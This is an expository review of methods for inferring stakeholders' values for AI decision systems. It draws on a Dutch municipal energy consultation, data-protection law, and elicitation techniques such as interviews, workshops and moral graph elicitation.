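# Inferring Stakeholders' Values for AI Decision Systems: Finding Which Values Matter and Estimating How Each Person Ranks Them

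## What has to be inferred, and why in two stages

Value inference is the task of finding which values bear on a decision and how each person with a stake in it ranks them. Researchers study it for AI systems that decide or advise on people's behalf, such as software that helps a municipality draft its energy policy. Such a system has many stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses it or is affected by its decisions, and they disagree. If a developer builds in one fixed ranking, it will probably be that of a small and powerful group, as Liscio warns in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024). The alternative is to find out what the stakeholders of each decision care about. Researchers usually do this in two stages. They first list the values that matter to the decision, then estimate how each person ranks them.

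### Values and preferences

A value, in this literature, is an abstract standard, such as fairness or self-determination, that a person treats as a reason for choices. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from a search that ended in November 2023 and found that many authors use "value", "goal" and "preference" interchangeably. They propose a distinction in which values are the most general, a goal is the form a value takes in a particular situation, and a preference is a priority between options, based on the person's goals and values. Someone who values sustainability may form the goal of burning less gas and then prefer a heat pump to a new boiler.

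Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They report that 79% neither define nor describe values and 82% use preferences as a substitute for them. The 82% figure was likely to be high because the team drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, which makes the 79% figure uncertain. Still, the substitution is common, and Smart and colleagues trace it to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer what people value from what they do.

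People who rank their values differently can make the same choice. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two neighbours who install solar panels, one for the climate and the other because the panels will pay for themselves. An observer who sees only the panels can't tell which neighbour ranks sustainability above saving money and which ranks them the other way round. The paper adds that a household with panels may have had both values in mind, or neither.

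Now suppose the municipality proposes a shared heating network that is cleaner than gas and costs a little more. Someone who looked only at the roofs would predict the same answer from both households, while someone who knew the rankings would expect the green neighbour to join and the thrifty one to stay with gas. The main benefit of a ranking of values is that a system can apply it to options that these people have not yet been asked about. Liscio and colleagues make the same argument for policy-makers, who could use the trade-offs behind support for a solar subsidy in long-term planning and in similar future decisions.

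How far the ranking carries over to other decisions depends on how stable people's values are. Liscio and colleagues rely on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that value priorities tend to be stable over time. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, stress instead that values shift with culture and experience, and that people often compromise on them in the short run. A ranking is probably a decent guide to next year's heating decision but a poor one to a decision on another subject in ten years.

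*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of choices, concluding that an observer can infer the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with a calibrated estimate of the uncertainty. It deals with social preferences, which researchers study through games with known payoffs. An experimenter who sets the payoffs can keep designing games until two motives lead to different moves. A municipality, by contrast, sees each household buy solar panels only once, and it did not design the purchase to distinguish thrift from concern for the climate.

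### The value list

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) argues for context-specific values, which apply to one decision context and are defined in terms of it. It considers psychologists' lists of values, which are meant to apply everywhere, too generic for practical work. Schwartz's list, for example, includes universalism, achievement and security. One context-specific value is "nature and landscape", from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where its definition centres on preserving the Frisian landscape. A value list is the set of context-specific values for one context, each with its definition.

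How each value is defined matters as much as what it is called. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. One person defends the factory because it is good for the community, and another opposes it because it is bad for the community, so both appeal to the same abstract value. The data won't show their disagreement if the list contains only that value, but will if local prosperity and clean surroundings are separate entries.

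Context can also change how one person ranks the values. In Liscio's example, someone generally ranks freedom above safety but reverses them during a pandemic. So a ranking from one context is at best a first guess in another, even when both contexts have the same list of values.

### Rankings and weights

A value system is one person's ranking of the values on the list. Under the definition that Liscio and colleagues adopted in 2024, for any two values, the person either ranks one higher or ties them. The ranking is also transitive, so someone who puts sustainability above cost and cost above leadership also puts sustainability above leadership. Five values can be ranked in 120 ways without ties and in 541 ways if ties are allowed.

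A ranking needs no units, so nobody has to measure how much sustainability rooftop solar panels deliver. It is also easy to read back to the person for correction. But it doesn't show how much more one value matters than another. A householder who would pay nothing to help the climate and one who cares about the climate almost as much as about money can both have the ranking "savings, then sustainability", but they will answer differently when the heating network costs five euros more a month.

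Weights supply the distance, but they require a value grounding for each value, which is a computable measure of how far an option serves it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a driver choosing between two routes. Efficiency is negative travel time and sustainability is negative fuel consumption, so numbers closer to zero are better. The driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, so an option's score is twice its efficiency plus its sustainability. The last column below recalculates the score with fuel measured in a unit twice as large.

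| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Score at 2:1 | Score at 2:1, larger fuel unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −4.8 |

In the original units the highway scores higher, although it is slower and the driver cares more about time. It loses 0.3 on efficiency, which counts double, but gains 0.8 on sustainability. Someone who knew only the driver's ranking, and used the second value only to break ties, would have sent the car through the city centre. A ranking alone cannot express that a large enough gain on a less important value makes up for a small loss on a more important one.

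Weights also have a drawback, which the last column shows: the result depends on the units. Only the unit for fuel has changed there, and the weights are still 2:1, but the city centre now wins. "Twice as important" means nothing until someone has fixed the scales, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that readers must take the scales into account when interpreting weights. A stakeholder who says that efficiency matters twice as much to her has almost certainly not chosen a unit for fuel.

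With the same numbers in their original units, any driver whose weight on efficiency is less than about 2.7 times their weight on sustainability takes the highway. Some of these drivers put efficiency first and others put sustainability first, so, as with the two roofs, one trip is not enough to tell even how a driver orders two values.

Adding up weighted scores also assumes that a large enough gain on one value can make up for a loss on any other. Some people would refuse to spoil a landscape for any amount of savings. No finite weight can represent that refusal in general, though a very large one will produce the same choices for a fixed set of options.

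Both forms assume that a person's values can be fully ordered. A ranking makes this assumption explicit, while weights imply it by giving every option a single number, so that any two options can be compared. Liscio and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that a person might find some values incomparable, which differs from a tie, where the person has compared two values and found them equal. They use complete rankings as an initial step because combining incomplete rankings fairly across people is hard. This reason is practical and isn't evidence about how people think, which limits how far anyone can rely on the estimates.

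### The framework

Liscio and colleagues set out the usual division of the work in 2023. The first stage, value identification, is finding which values are relevant to the context. The second, value estimation, is working out how each stakeholder prioritises them. Aggregation then combines the resulting individual value systems into a collective one, so *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), a paper on aggregation, could take its individual value systems from an earlier estimation study.

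Later authors have mostly kept this scheme. Tzeng and Dignum restate it in their account of how values get into AI systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also restates it, but objects that it leaves out value learning, which is working out from examples how well a decision serves a given value. The objection is fair, at least for weights, which are useless without a value grounding. Liscio's thesis leaves aggregation outside the process and adds a separate step between identification and estimation, called value classification, in which a text is labelled with the values it expresses. Since these labels are evidence for the ranking, classification could equally be part of estimation.

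Values are identified first and ranked second, mainly because the list of values is shared while each person has their own ranking. Two people's rankings can be compared only if they cover the same values, so someone has to settle the list for everybody before estimating anybody's ranking. Estimation methods assume this has been done. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the values have already been identified, and Liscio and colleagues fix one set of values for all participants. The two stages also require different work. Deciding which values are relevant takes human judgement and a broad group of stakeholders, while estimation repeats one procedure for each person and is easier to automate. According to Liscio and colleagues in 2023, neither stage can be left to computation alone, because people's values are often implicit and may take shape only in concrete situations.

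The drawback of the division is that mistakes in the list carry over into the rankings unnoticed. Suppose a third neighbour bought her panels because she was fed up with the power company and wanted to make her own electricity. If the list holds only sustainability and saving money, the estimation method will still rank those two for her, and the result will not show that her actual reason was missing.

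Overlapping values cause a different problem, because they can change a person's ranking even when the person's remarks stay the same. Suppose a person makes six remarks about the environment and four about money, and the method ranks values by counting remarks. If the list has a single environmental value, the environment comes first. If it has both "sustainability" and "care for nature", and the annotators divide the six remarks evenly between them, money comes first with four remarks against three for each of the others. Similarly, when values rise and fall together, the data contain little that can separate their weights, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name such correlations as a complication in their simulated road network.

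For these reasons, the organisers may have to return to an earlier step. Liscio and colleagues imagine Amber, a participant in an online debate on COVID-19 rules, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from the collective one. The list of values may lack something she cares about, in which case the organisers have to reopen identification. The method may have misread what she did and wrote, which is an error in estimation. Or she may dispute that she differs from the group, which is a matter for aggregation. The discrepancy looks the same in each case, so somebody has to ask her. In 2023 Liscio and colleagues described the influence of identification on the later steps as largely unexplored.

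### The kinds of evidence

Choices, such as votes or points that people give to policy options, are easy to collect in large numbers but are usually consistent with several rankings of values. People often name a value outright when they write or say why they made a choice, but these stated reasons are reliable only if they really weighed that value before choosing. Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour over time, such as a driver's trips over several months, to infer the goals that would explain it. Critics object that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's values from their lapses in rationality. Questionnaire answers address values directly, but they tend to be incomplete and hypothetical and may not match what people do in real life. Conversation allows a follow-up question about one concrete choice, which is useful because, as McKinlay and colleagues report,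 people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples.

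## Deciding whose values count and collecting the evidence

Before collecting this evidence, the organisers have to settle which decision it will inform and whose values matter to it. These two questions depend on each other. When a municipality chooses sites for wind turbines, the people living near the possible sites have the most at stake, but everyone who pays an energy bill has a stake in who will own the turbines. The organisers should therefore define the decision by specifying who will make it, what is still open and what the decision-makers have already ruled out.

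### Drawing up the stakeholders

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing value sensitive design, an approach to building technology around human values, at the University of Washington around 1990. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. Designers are more likely to overlook indirect stakeholders, because these people have no contact with the system and designers won't hear from them without seeking them out.

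Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, made such a list for a tool that draws a university class's online discussion as a network of students, posts and comments. The direct stakeholders were instructors and students. Chen and Zhu separated students who would use the tool from those who would reject it, because the instructor often decides whether a class adopts it. The indirect stakeholders included the technical staff who would have to support the tool, and academic advisers, whom an instructor might contact about a student inactive for weeks. They also included students in future classes, whose discussions someone might compare with the present class's, but whom no survey could have reached because they had not enrolled yet.

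Chen and Zhu drew up this list from what they knew of similar classes and from inspecting the tool. That is an easy and sensible first step, but it finds only the people the analysts can think of. An obvious second step is to ask each stakeholder on the list who else would be affected.

IEEE 7000, an engineering standard from 2021, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. An organisation that follows it studies the context of the planned system and identifies the relevant stakeholders. It then works out the benefits and harms for direct and indirect stakeholders, along with the system's effects on people's character and on moral duties. It groups these effects by the value they concern, ranks the groups and derives requirements that engineers can trace back to a value. The standard is voluntary, and a team that follows it still has to find out who the stakeholders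 of its own system are, such as the people who live next to wind turbines.

In a consultation on energy policy, the direct stakeholders are the residents who answer and the officials and councillors who use the results. The indirect stakeholders include residents who don't answer, children, tourists, and people across the municipal border who will see the turbines from their homes.

### Participatory Value Evaluation

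Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE) is an online consultation in which people divide points or a budget among policy options and explain why. Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed it. Gemeente Zoeterwoude's *Rapport raadpleging energietransitie Zoeterwoude maart 2024* (2024), a report on another Dutch town's consultation, describes the idea as putting residents in a policymaker's seat for about 15 minutes. The procedure, as Itten and Mouter (2022), in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*, describe it, runs roughly as follows:

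1. The organisers state the decision and its constraints, and draw up several options that the government cannot pursue all at once.
2. They describe the main effects of each option, in numbers where they can.
3. Participants compare the options on these effects.
4. Participants divide 100 points among the options, and may add ideas of their own.
5. They write down why they chose as they did and what worries them.

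The fixed number of points makes people trade the options off against each other, which an ordinary opinion poll does not. But the points measure only relative support, so a resident who is delighted with two options and one who finds the same two the least bad can both split their points 50–50.

Most participants also work through the material alone, so they can't question an expert or hear a neighbour's objection. Itten and Mouter accept that people express better-considered preferences after deliberation. The Frisian consultation tried to make up for this by bringing together a small group of residents before the online stage and another after it.

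### The Súdwest-Fryslân consultation

Súdwest-Fryslân is a large, thinly populated municipality in the north of the Netherlands, where several wind projects had caused conflict between residents, energy companies and the municipality. In 2020 it had to propose its contribution to the regional energy strategy and decided to involve residents from the start. Burgerforum Súdwest-Fryslân's *De energietransitie als ‘samenbeschikking’ van gemeente en Mienskip* (2021), the advice of the citizens' forum that later interpreted the results, reports that the municipality set no limits in advance except to ask residents to heed the strategy's requirements.

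Forty-five residents met on 7 March 2020 to draft the options, with seven experts to answer their questions and seven moderators. The organisers had drawn the residents at random from people who answered a public call, aiming for a mix of areas, ages, genders and professions. The residents produced six options for generating half of the municipality's energy sustainably by 2030, including energy storage, which was new to the municipality.

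The online consultation ran from 10 April to 17 May and was open to residents aged 14 and over, according to the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG, 2021). The original report, *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020), gives the number of participants as 1,376 in its title, but Itten and Mouter mostly put it at 1,356. Each participant had 100 points to divide among the six options. Two sets of averages have been published.

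| Option | What it meant | Average points, Liscio and colleagues | Average points, Itten and Mouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | The municipality stays in charge and relieves residents of the work | 29.05 | 31.59 |
| The residents do it themselves | Residents generate their own energy and keep control | 21.72 | 23.36 |
| The market decides | Companies propose projects and must involve residents | 9.39 | 9.93 |
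| Large-scale generation in a few places | Big wind and solar parks, but few sites | 15.01 | 16.17 |
| Focus on storage | The municipality becomes the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 | 13.89 |
| Become the energy provider | The municipality generates energy for the rest of the country | 4.71 | 5.05 |

The averages in Liscio and colleagues' 2024 paper add up to about 93, and those in Itten and Mouter's add up to about 100. Neither paper explains the difference. One guess is that some participants didn't distribute all their points, which would bring the total below 100. The order of the options is the same in both sets.

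Participants disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. "Become the energy provider" got nothing from 800 participants, although younger people gave it significantly more than others. "The market decides" got nothing from 611, and more highly educated participants gave it more than others.

Participants could also write a reason for each option they had given points to. Liscio and colleagues counted 3,229 reasons from 876 people, an average of about 3.7 each.

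### What the design has already decided

Some participants complained that they could not choose to do nothing, and others that the options left out hydrogen or nuclear energy. A resident who wanted the landscape left exactly as it was, for example, could only divide her points among plans she disliked. An analyst who read those points as support would misjudge her values, though what she wrote might still reveal them.

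The options also steer people towards certain values. Three of the six are about who should be in charge, so people naturally wrote about control. When annotators labelled the reasons with values, 349 of their 458 mentions of "leadership" came from reasons for the option named "The municipality takes the lead". Many residents may care about leadership in energy policy, but they had also just read the word "lead" in the option's name. Itten and Mouter judge that the options represented the municipality's trade-offs well, including landscape against climate action and autonomy against hierarchy. They may be right, but they helped to run the process. A consultation about energy bills in the same towns would probably have brought out other values.

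The wording of an option can also affect how participants rate it. In the description of the market option that Itten and Mouter reproduce, participants read that the market chooses "only those that make the most money" among possible solutions, and that the social returns are low. They then gave the option few points and wrote that they distrusted big energy companies from outside the region. Many of them surely distrusted these companies already, given the earlier conflicts over wind farms, but the data cannot separate the effect of that distrust from the effect of the description. Showing a random half of the participants a more neutral text would have made it possible to estimate the description's effect.

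Several options also combine different measures. "The municipality takes the lead" included help for people with little money and a division of costs and benefits between towns and villages. A resident could support it out of fairness without caring who was in charge.

Because people wrote reasons for the options they supported, we learn much less about why they rejected others. The consultation also asked about concerns, but in the dataset that Liscio and colleagues used, the 800 people who gave nothing to "Become the energy provider" have no stated reason for that refusal, though it may have been their strongest opinion.

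### Who is missing

Over 40,000 residents received an invitation, and there was at most about one participant for every 29 invitations. Participants made up 1.8% of residents aged 14 and over. This was a success by local standards, since an earlier consultation on spatial planning had drawn only 125 people. But only 26% of participants were women, and their education and age also differed from those of the municipality's population.

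| Group | Share of participants | Share of municipality |
|---|---|---|
| Highly educated | 62% | 26% |
| Low educated | 5% | 30% |
| Aged 14–25 | 4% | 11.6% |
| Aged 26–45 | 18% | 20.6% |
| Aged 46–65 | 48% | 29.4% |
| Over 65 | 29% | 22.1% |

Some of the causes were practical. The pandemic had closed the schools and cafés where the organisers had hoped to reach young people, and the website worked badly on phones and tablets. One participant thought many people found it difficult to divide points, and another expected residents who knew little about energy to drop out. The organisers recruited extra participants with little education through a survey company but still reached only 5%.

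Researchers usually check an open consultation against a representative sample of the population, but the municipality was too small to provide one. The researchers instead reweighted the answers by gender, age and education so that each underrepresented group counted in proportion to its share of the population. This changed the average points by at most two percentage points. The alderman, a member of the municipal executive, said that the council considered the consultation "scientifically sound and representative".

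The small change is weaker evidence than it looks, because reweighting by characteristics that predict the answers poorly will barely move the averages, whoever is missing. In Itten and Mouter's regression, gender, age, education, area and involvement with renewable energy together explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in the points for each option. The people who ignored the invitation may differ from those who accepted in something nobody measured, such as trust in the municipality. Reweighting also makes the results depend heavily on a few respondents. To raise the share of people with low education from 5% to 30%, each of roughly 70 people has to count six times.

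The stated reasons are also incomplete, because about 500 participants (36%) gave none. A method that relies on reasons provides no information about these people, and their silence probably wasn't random, since writing takes more time and confidence than moving points. Reweighting the average points doesn't correct for the missing reasons.

A report on a consultation should therefore include how many people the organisers invited, how many divided their points and how many wrote reasons. It should compare participants with the population, and those who wrote reasons with those who didn't. It should show the results before and after reweighting, and list the stakeholders the organisers never invited, such as children under 14 and people outside the municipality. Breaking the results down by how much the decision affects people is also useful. Participants in the wind-park area gave "The residents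 do it themselves" about seven points less than otherwise similar participants did, which an average for the whole municipality doesn't show.

### Consent and contesting an inference

Liscio and colleagues argued in 2023 that value inference is legitimate only if stakeholders consent to it and have an explicit way to question the results. Consent to a consultation is not enough, because someone who agrees to advise her municipality on energy hasn't agreed to let software rank her values, much less to let another department use the ranking later. The organisers should ask for that permission separately and say what they will infer, who will see it and which decisions it will inform.

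The same paper suggests that inferred values could support a richer idea of consent, in which a system checks whether an action fits a person's values as well as whether the person said yes. This could catch cases where someone clicked "agree" to something they would object to on reflection. But the check works only if the inferred values are right, so it can add to a person's permission but should not replace it.

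To contest an inference, a person has to see it and the evidence behind it. If the system shows her only that she ranks cost above landscape, she can object but can't point to the mistake. If it also shows the sentence it classified as a remark about cost, she can say that she was being sarcastic. Someone with the authority to change the record then has to answer her.

The Frisian process had such a channel for the group as a whole. After the online stage, a forum of 12 participants met three times to interpret the results and advise the council. One of the coordinators recalled that *Mienskip*, a Frisian word for the local community, had hardly come up in the written answers. He said the forum introduced the idea in its interpretation, and that an analyst might have missed it. The forum also used the word in the title of its advice. It may have recognised something that residents took for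 granted, or it may have added a theme of its own, and only the other participants could have confirmed which.

### Inferred values under data protection law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A ranking of values rarely states a political opinion outright, so the question is whether the rule also covers what someone could deduce from the data.

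The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the rule broadly. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that publishing the name of a person's partner can fall under Article 9, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so an organiser can't avoid it by arguing that the ranking is only an estimate. Austrian courts have also applied Article 9 to the postal company Österreichische Post, which had used social and demographic data to estimate people's affinity with political parties.

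None of these cases concerned a ranking of values, but many such rankings probably count as special-category data. Whether the municipality, the residents or the market should run the energy supply is a political question, and how a person ranks leadership and self-determination is some evidence of her view. The rankings fit the category of "philosophical beliefs" less clearly, because wanting the municipality to spend its money well is hard to call a philosophical belief. It is safest to treat the rankings as special-category data and obtain explicit consent to the inference itself.

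The regulation covers only information about identifiable people, so a municipality may publish averages that it cannot trace back to anyone. Individual rankings are harder to make anonymous. A system can ask a person about her ranking, or apply it to her next decision, only if someone keeps a record of which ranking is hers. People's written reasons can also identify them without names, for example when someone mentions the turbine behind his farm.

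### Incentives to misreport

After the Frisian consultation, the council unanimously adopted the forum's advice, ruled out more turbines in the IJsselmeer (a large lake), and decided to buy part of an existing wind park. When people's answers can affect policy this much, some of them have a reason to exaggerate.

When points are averaged, one person gains little by exaggerating. A resident who would honestly give storage 60 points and another option 40 could give storage all 100, but among 1,376 participants this would raise storage's average by only 0.03 points. A coordinated campaign could change the ranking. If 100 residents each moved 40 points to storage from, say, the municipality's option, storage's average would rise by about 2.9 points and overtake "Large-scale generation in a few places".

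One person can distort the collective ranking far more when it is egalitarian, meaning that it keeps the distance to the person furthest from it as small as possible. Liscio and colleagues warned in 2023 that a single false report can significantly change the result. Suppose 100 residents each state how much weight, from 0 to 100, the landscape should get. Their honest answers run from 40 to 60, and only Anna is at 60. The egalitarian result is halfway between the lowest and highest answers, at 50. If Anna claims to be at 80, the result moves to 60, which is what she wanted. The average would have risen by only 0.2, and the median would not have moved, because Anna was already above it.

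Discarding extreme answers would stop Anna, but it would also exclude a resident who lives beside the turbines and honestly gives the landscape 80. The egalitarian rule is meant to protect people like her, and nobody can distinguish her from Anna by the numbers alone. Liscio and colleagues call for ways to reward truthful answers, and for tests of how well each step, and the whole process, withstands different numbers of dishonest participants. Organisers can run a simple version of such a test before they choose a rule, by replacing some answers with false ones and measuring how much the collective ranking changes.

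## Drawing up the value list with stakeholders

Once the organisers know whose values count, they can borrow a list of values from psychology, draw one up with the stakeholders, or do both. Borrowing is much quicker, but psychologists did not write their lists for decisions about wind turbines.

### Ready-made lists

Schwartz's list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that these are basic motives that people in all cultures recognise. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Schwartz (2022) describes two main conflicts. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, which includes tradition and security. Self-transcendence, meaning concern for other people and nature, conflicts with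 self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement. Schwartz and co-authors (2012) refined the circle into nineteen narrower values. For example, they split universalism into concern for equality, protection of nature, and tolerance.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory for a different purpose, to explain why people from different cultures and political camps disagree about what is morally wrong. Its foundations are kinds of moral intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Because the theory covers only moral judgement, a resident who mainly wants a lower energy bill would find no obvious match for that on the list.

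Borrowing an existing list of values saves the work of developing and testing a new one. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites findings from 82 countries as evidence that the theory holds across cultures. Researchers who use the same list can also compare their results. And the lists are easy to apply. For *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), a language model labelled 120 moral dilemmas, half with moral foundations and half with Schwartz's values. Three graduate students then checked the labels on each dilemma, and average agreement was 80.3% for the foundations and 83.5% for Schwartz's values. But the students judged only whether the labels were appropriate, so their check can't show which values the lists lack.

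The argument against using a universal list is that it gives little information about a particular decision. According to the same overview, individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but most groups have a similar average order. Two municipalities could therefore rank Schwartz's values similarly on average while their residents disagree over quite different issues.

A general list can also miss concerns that only the people affected would notice. *Elicitation of situated values* (Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for nursing homes that detects when an elderly person has fallen. Its designers considered privacy, so relatives and carers would see a virtual model of the room instead of camera images. But the designers overlooked the moral burden on relatives who could now watch over someone at any hour, which the relatives could have told them about. Schwartz's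 list would not have helped much, because benevolence covers the wish to look after a parent but not the dread of always being on duty.

### Interviews, pictures, stories and cards

In an interview, a participant says what she wants or objects to, and the interviewer keeps asking why it matters. Pommeranz and colleagues give the example of an employee who thinks it is important to be allowed to work at home. When the interviewer asks why, she says that it lets her decide for herself where to work. If asked why that matters, she may explain that she wants to govern herself, which shows that she values autonomy even though she never used the word. Analysts then identify the values in the transcripts and give each one a definition and a few typical quotations.

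Interviews produce a lot of material from few people. At five one-hour interviews a day, one interviewer would have needed 275 working days to speak to 1,376 Frisian residents, before starting the analysis. Interviewing a few dozen people is more realistic, so the organisers have to choose people who cover every group of stakeholders.

Some researchers doubt that interviewers can find people's values by asking about them. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions the idea that values are preferences already in people's minds that can simply be collected, and examines what designers do with their answers when an interviewer asks about values. A resident who tells a municipal official that she cares about fairness may likewise be defending her position as much as describing it. Asking her about something specific that she did or saw probably helps.

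Photographs keep the conversation on specific things. Participants take pictures of places or moments that matter to them and explain them to a researcher. Hundreds of people can take pictures at once, but someone still has to discuss the pictures with each person, so in practice the method can include about as many people as interviews can. Pommeranz and colleagues propose easing this limit with a mobile app, where stakeholders record situations and reflect on them on the spot, and a website, where they analyse the results with the designers.

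With video, the organisers supply the images. Participants watch a short film, perhaps of a planned wind park, and say what pleases or bothers them. A film can reach thousands of people online, but somebody then has to analyse thousands of comments. The film can also influence what participants say, as the description of the market option may have done in Súdwest-Fryslân.

A value scenario is a short story about a technology after many people have adopted it, including its effects on people who never chose to use it. A scenario about energy policy might follow a farmer who rents out land for a turbine and a neighbour who hears it for twenty years. Participants read the story, or write one, and discuss what each character could lose. This is a good way to find effects that appear only after years, as well as conflicts between values. A discussion works with perhaps ten people, but organisers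 can send the story to many more with a few written questions.

The Envisioning Cards come from value sensitive design. The original set has 32 cards on four themes: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology is everywhere). Each card has a title and picture on one side and a short exercise on the other. A small group does the exercise together and writes down anyone or anything it had overlooked. The cards are mainly for designers, researchers and teachers, so a group of residents would probably need a facilitator.

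### A diary and a workshop

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these ideas in a study of researchers who use language models as assistants. Two weeks before the workshops, the 12 participants received a digital diary to record moments when a model's response did not fit the situation. They noted what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

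They then met in four groups of three for about three hours. Each participant presented two diary entries, worked out why each incident mattered, and used that to identify the value at stake. The facilitators explained what they meant by a value but offered no list, because participants might simply have picked from it. Each group then chose one kind of problem and designed ways for users to deal with it.

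One participant, for example, had asked for advice on handling distress among people taking part in a study. The model suggested that a study of lived experience should include people in a mental health crisis. This participant's group later adopted the goal of working carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people.

Most of the values that the groups named were specific to research. Participants repeatedly named scientific integrity and reliability, and also mentioned accuracy, replicability, methodological consistency, interpretability, nuance, intellectual humility, critical self-reflection, confidence in one's own knowledge and the uniqueness of a contribution. The general values were sustainability, human care and respect, which participants wanted to uphold outside research too. One group noticed that reliability and sustainability can conflict. Schwartz's ten values have no obvious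 counterpart to replicability, which a good research assistant could not ignore.

Arzberger and colleagues also found that some values were means to others. Participants wanted the model to be transparent and consistent largely so that they could do honest work themselves. Whoever compiles a list has to decide whether to include both the means and the end, since counting them separately can distort a ranking in the same way that overlapping values can.

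The study found many candidate values, but it was not designed to produce a finished list. The participants came from the team's academic networks, and nobody represented the people their research affects. The four groups shared some scientific values but differed on the rest, so a fifth group would probably have added more. Participants often struggled to derive a value from an incident, even with a facilitator present. Liscio had already argued for context-specific values, so the study is not independent support for them.

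### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Participants each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what the model should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and a user asking about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021.

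The method, called moral graph elicitation, defines a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. If someone starts with a slogan, the chatbot, which runs on GPT-4, asks what good thing they see behind it. It can also ask about a time when the person lived by the value, or about someone they admire. It then checks which of the things the person pays attention to matter in themselves. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants one that is intimate and open at the right time, but only the intimacy reflects what she values in friendship.

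A language model writes up the result as a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant can correct. The list is the most important part because it distinguishes values that share a name. Of three people who value honesty, one might watch for doubts about the evidence, another for ways a listener could misunderstand, and the third for whether the words feel true. Each would get a different card, though most general lists would use one word for all three values.

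Before showing a participant a new card, the system looks for an existing one that would direct attention to the same things. If it finds one, the participant sees that card instead and says how well it fits. The process ended with 85 distinct cards. It gave 97% of participants a card, and 95% felt that the card they shared with others represented them well.

Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete conversation, which makes these percentages a little less impressive. A woman began by saying that life is sacred and abortion is murder. After several questions about her own past, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this must not apply to other religions. The chatbot reassured her and asked again. She refused again, but finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians".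 The printed card includes neither that condition nor the sanctity of life. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as an example of finding the value behind an ideological statement, but it could equally be an example of losing the value she started with.

The next step compares the cards. The paper defines value A as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This may be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because it balances B with something else that matters. GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from B to A, and participants answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether that person became wiser.

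In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the real goal was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. Participants agreed that the parent had become wiser. They did not rank igniting curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other would only change what the parent cared about.

When a majority agrees with a story, the system draws an arrow from B to A for that context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph, which had 100 arrows in this study. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, then identifies the leading values. A card ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked cards.

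This gives a collective ordering, which cannot be used as one person's value system. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, and each participant judged only three stories. They also judged whether a fictional person had become wiser, not which value mattered more to the participants themselves. A parent can agree that curiosity is the wiser guide and still put discipline first. A value list can therefore use the cards without most of the arrows, though 85 cards are far too many for anyone to rank.

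Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Elsewhere the paper cites the same 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winner over their own, which is a stronger claim than that they accepted where their value was placed.

There is also some evidence that the graph brings out relevant experience. Sixty participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one value on one question, and the value came from only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

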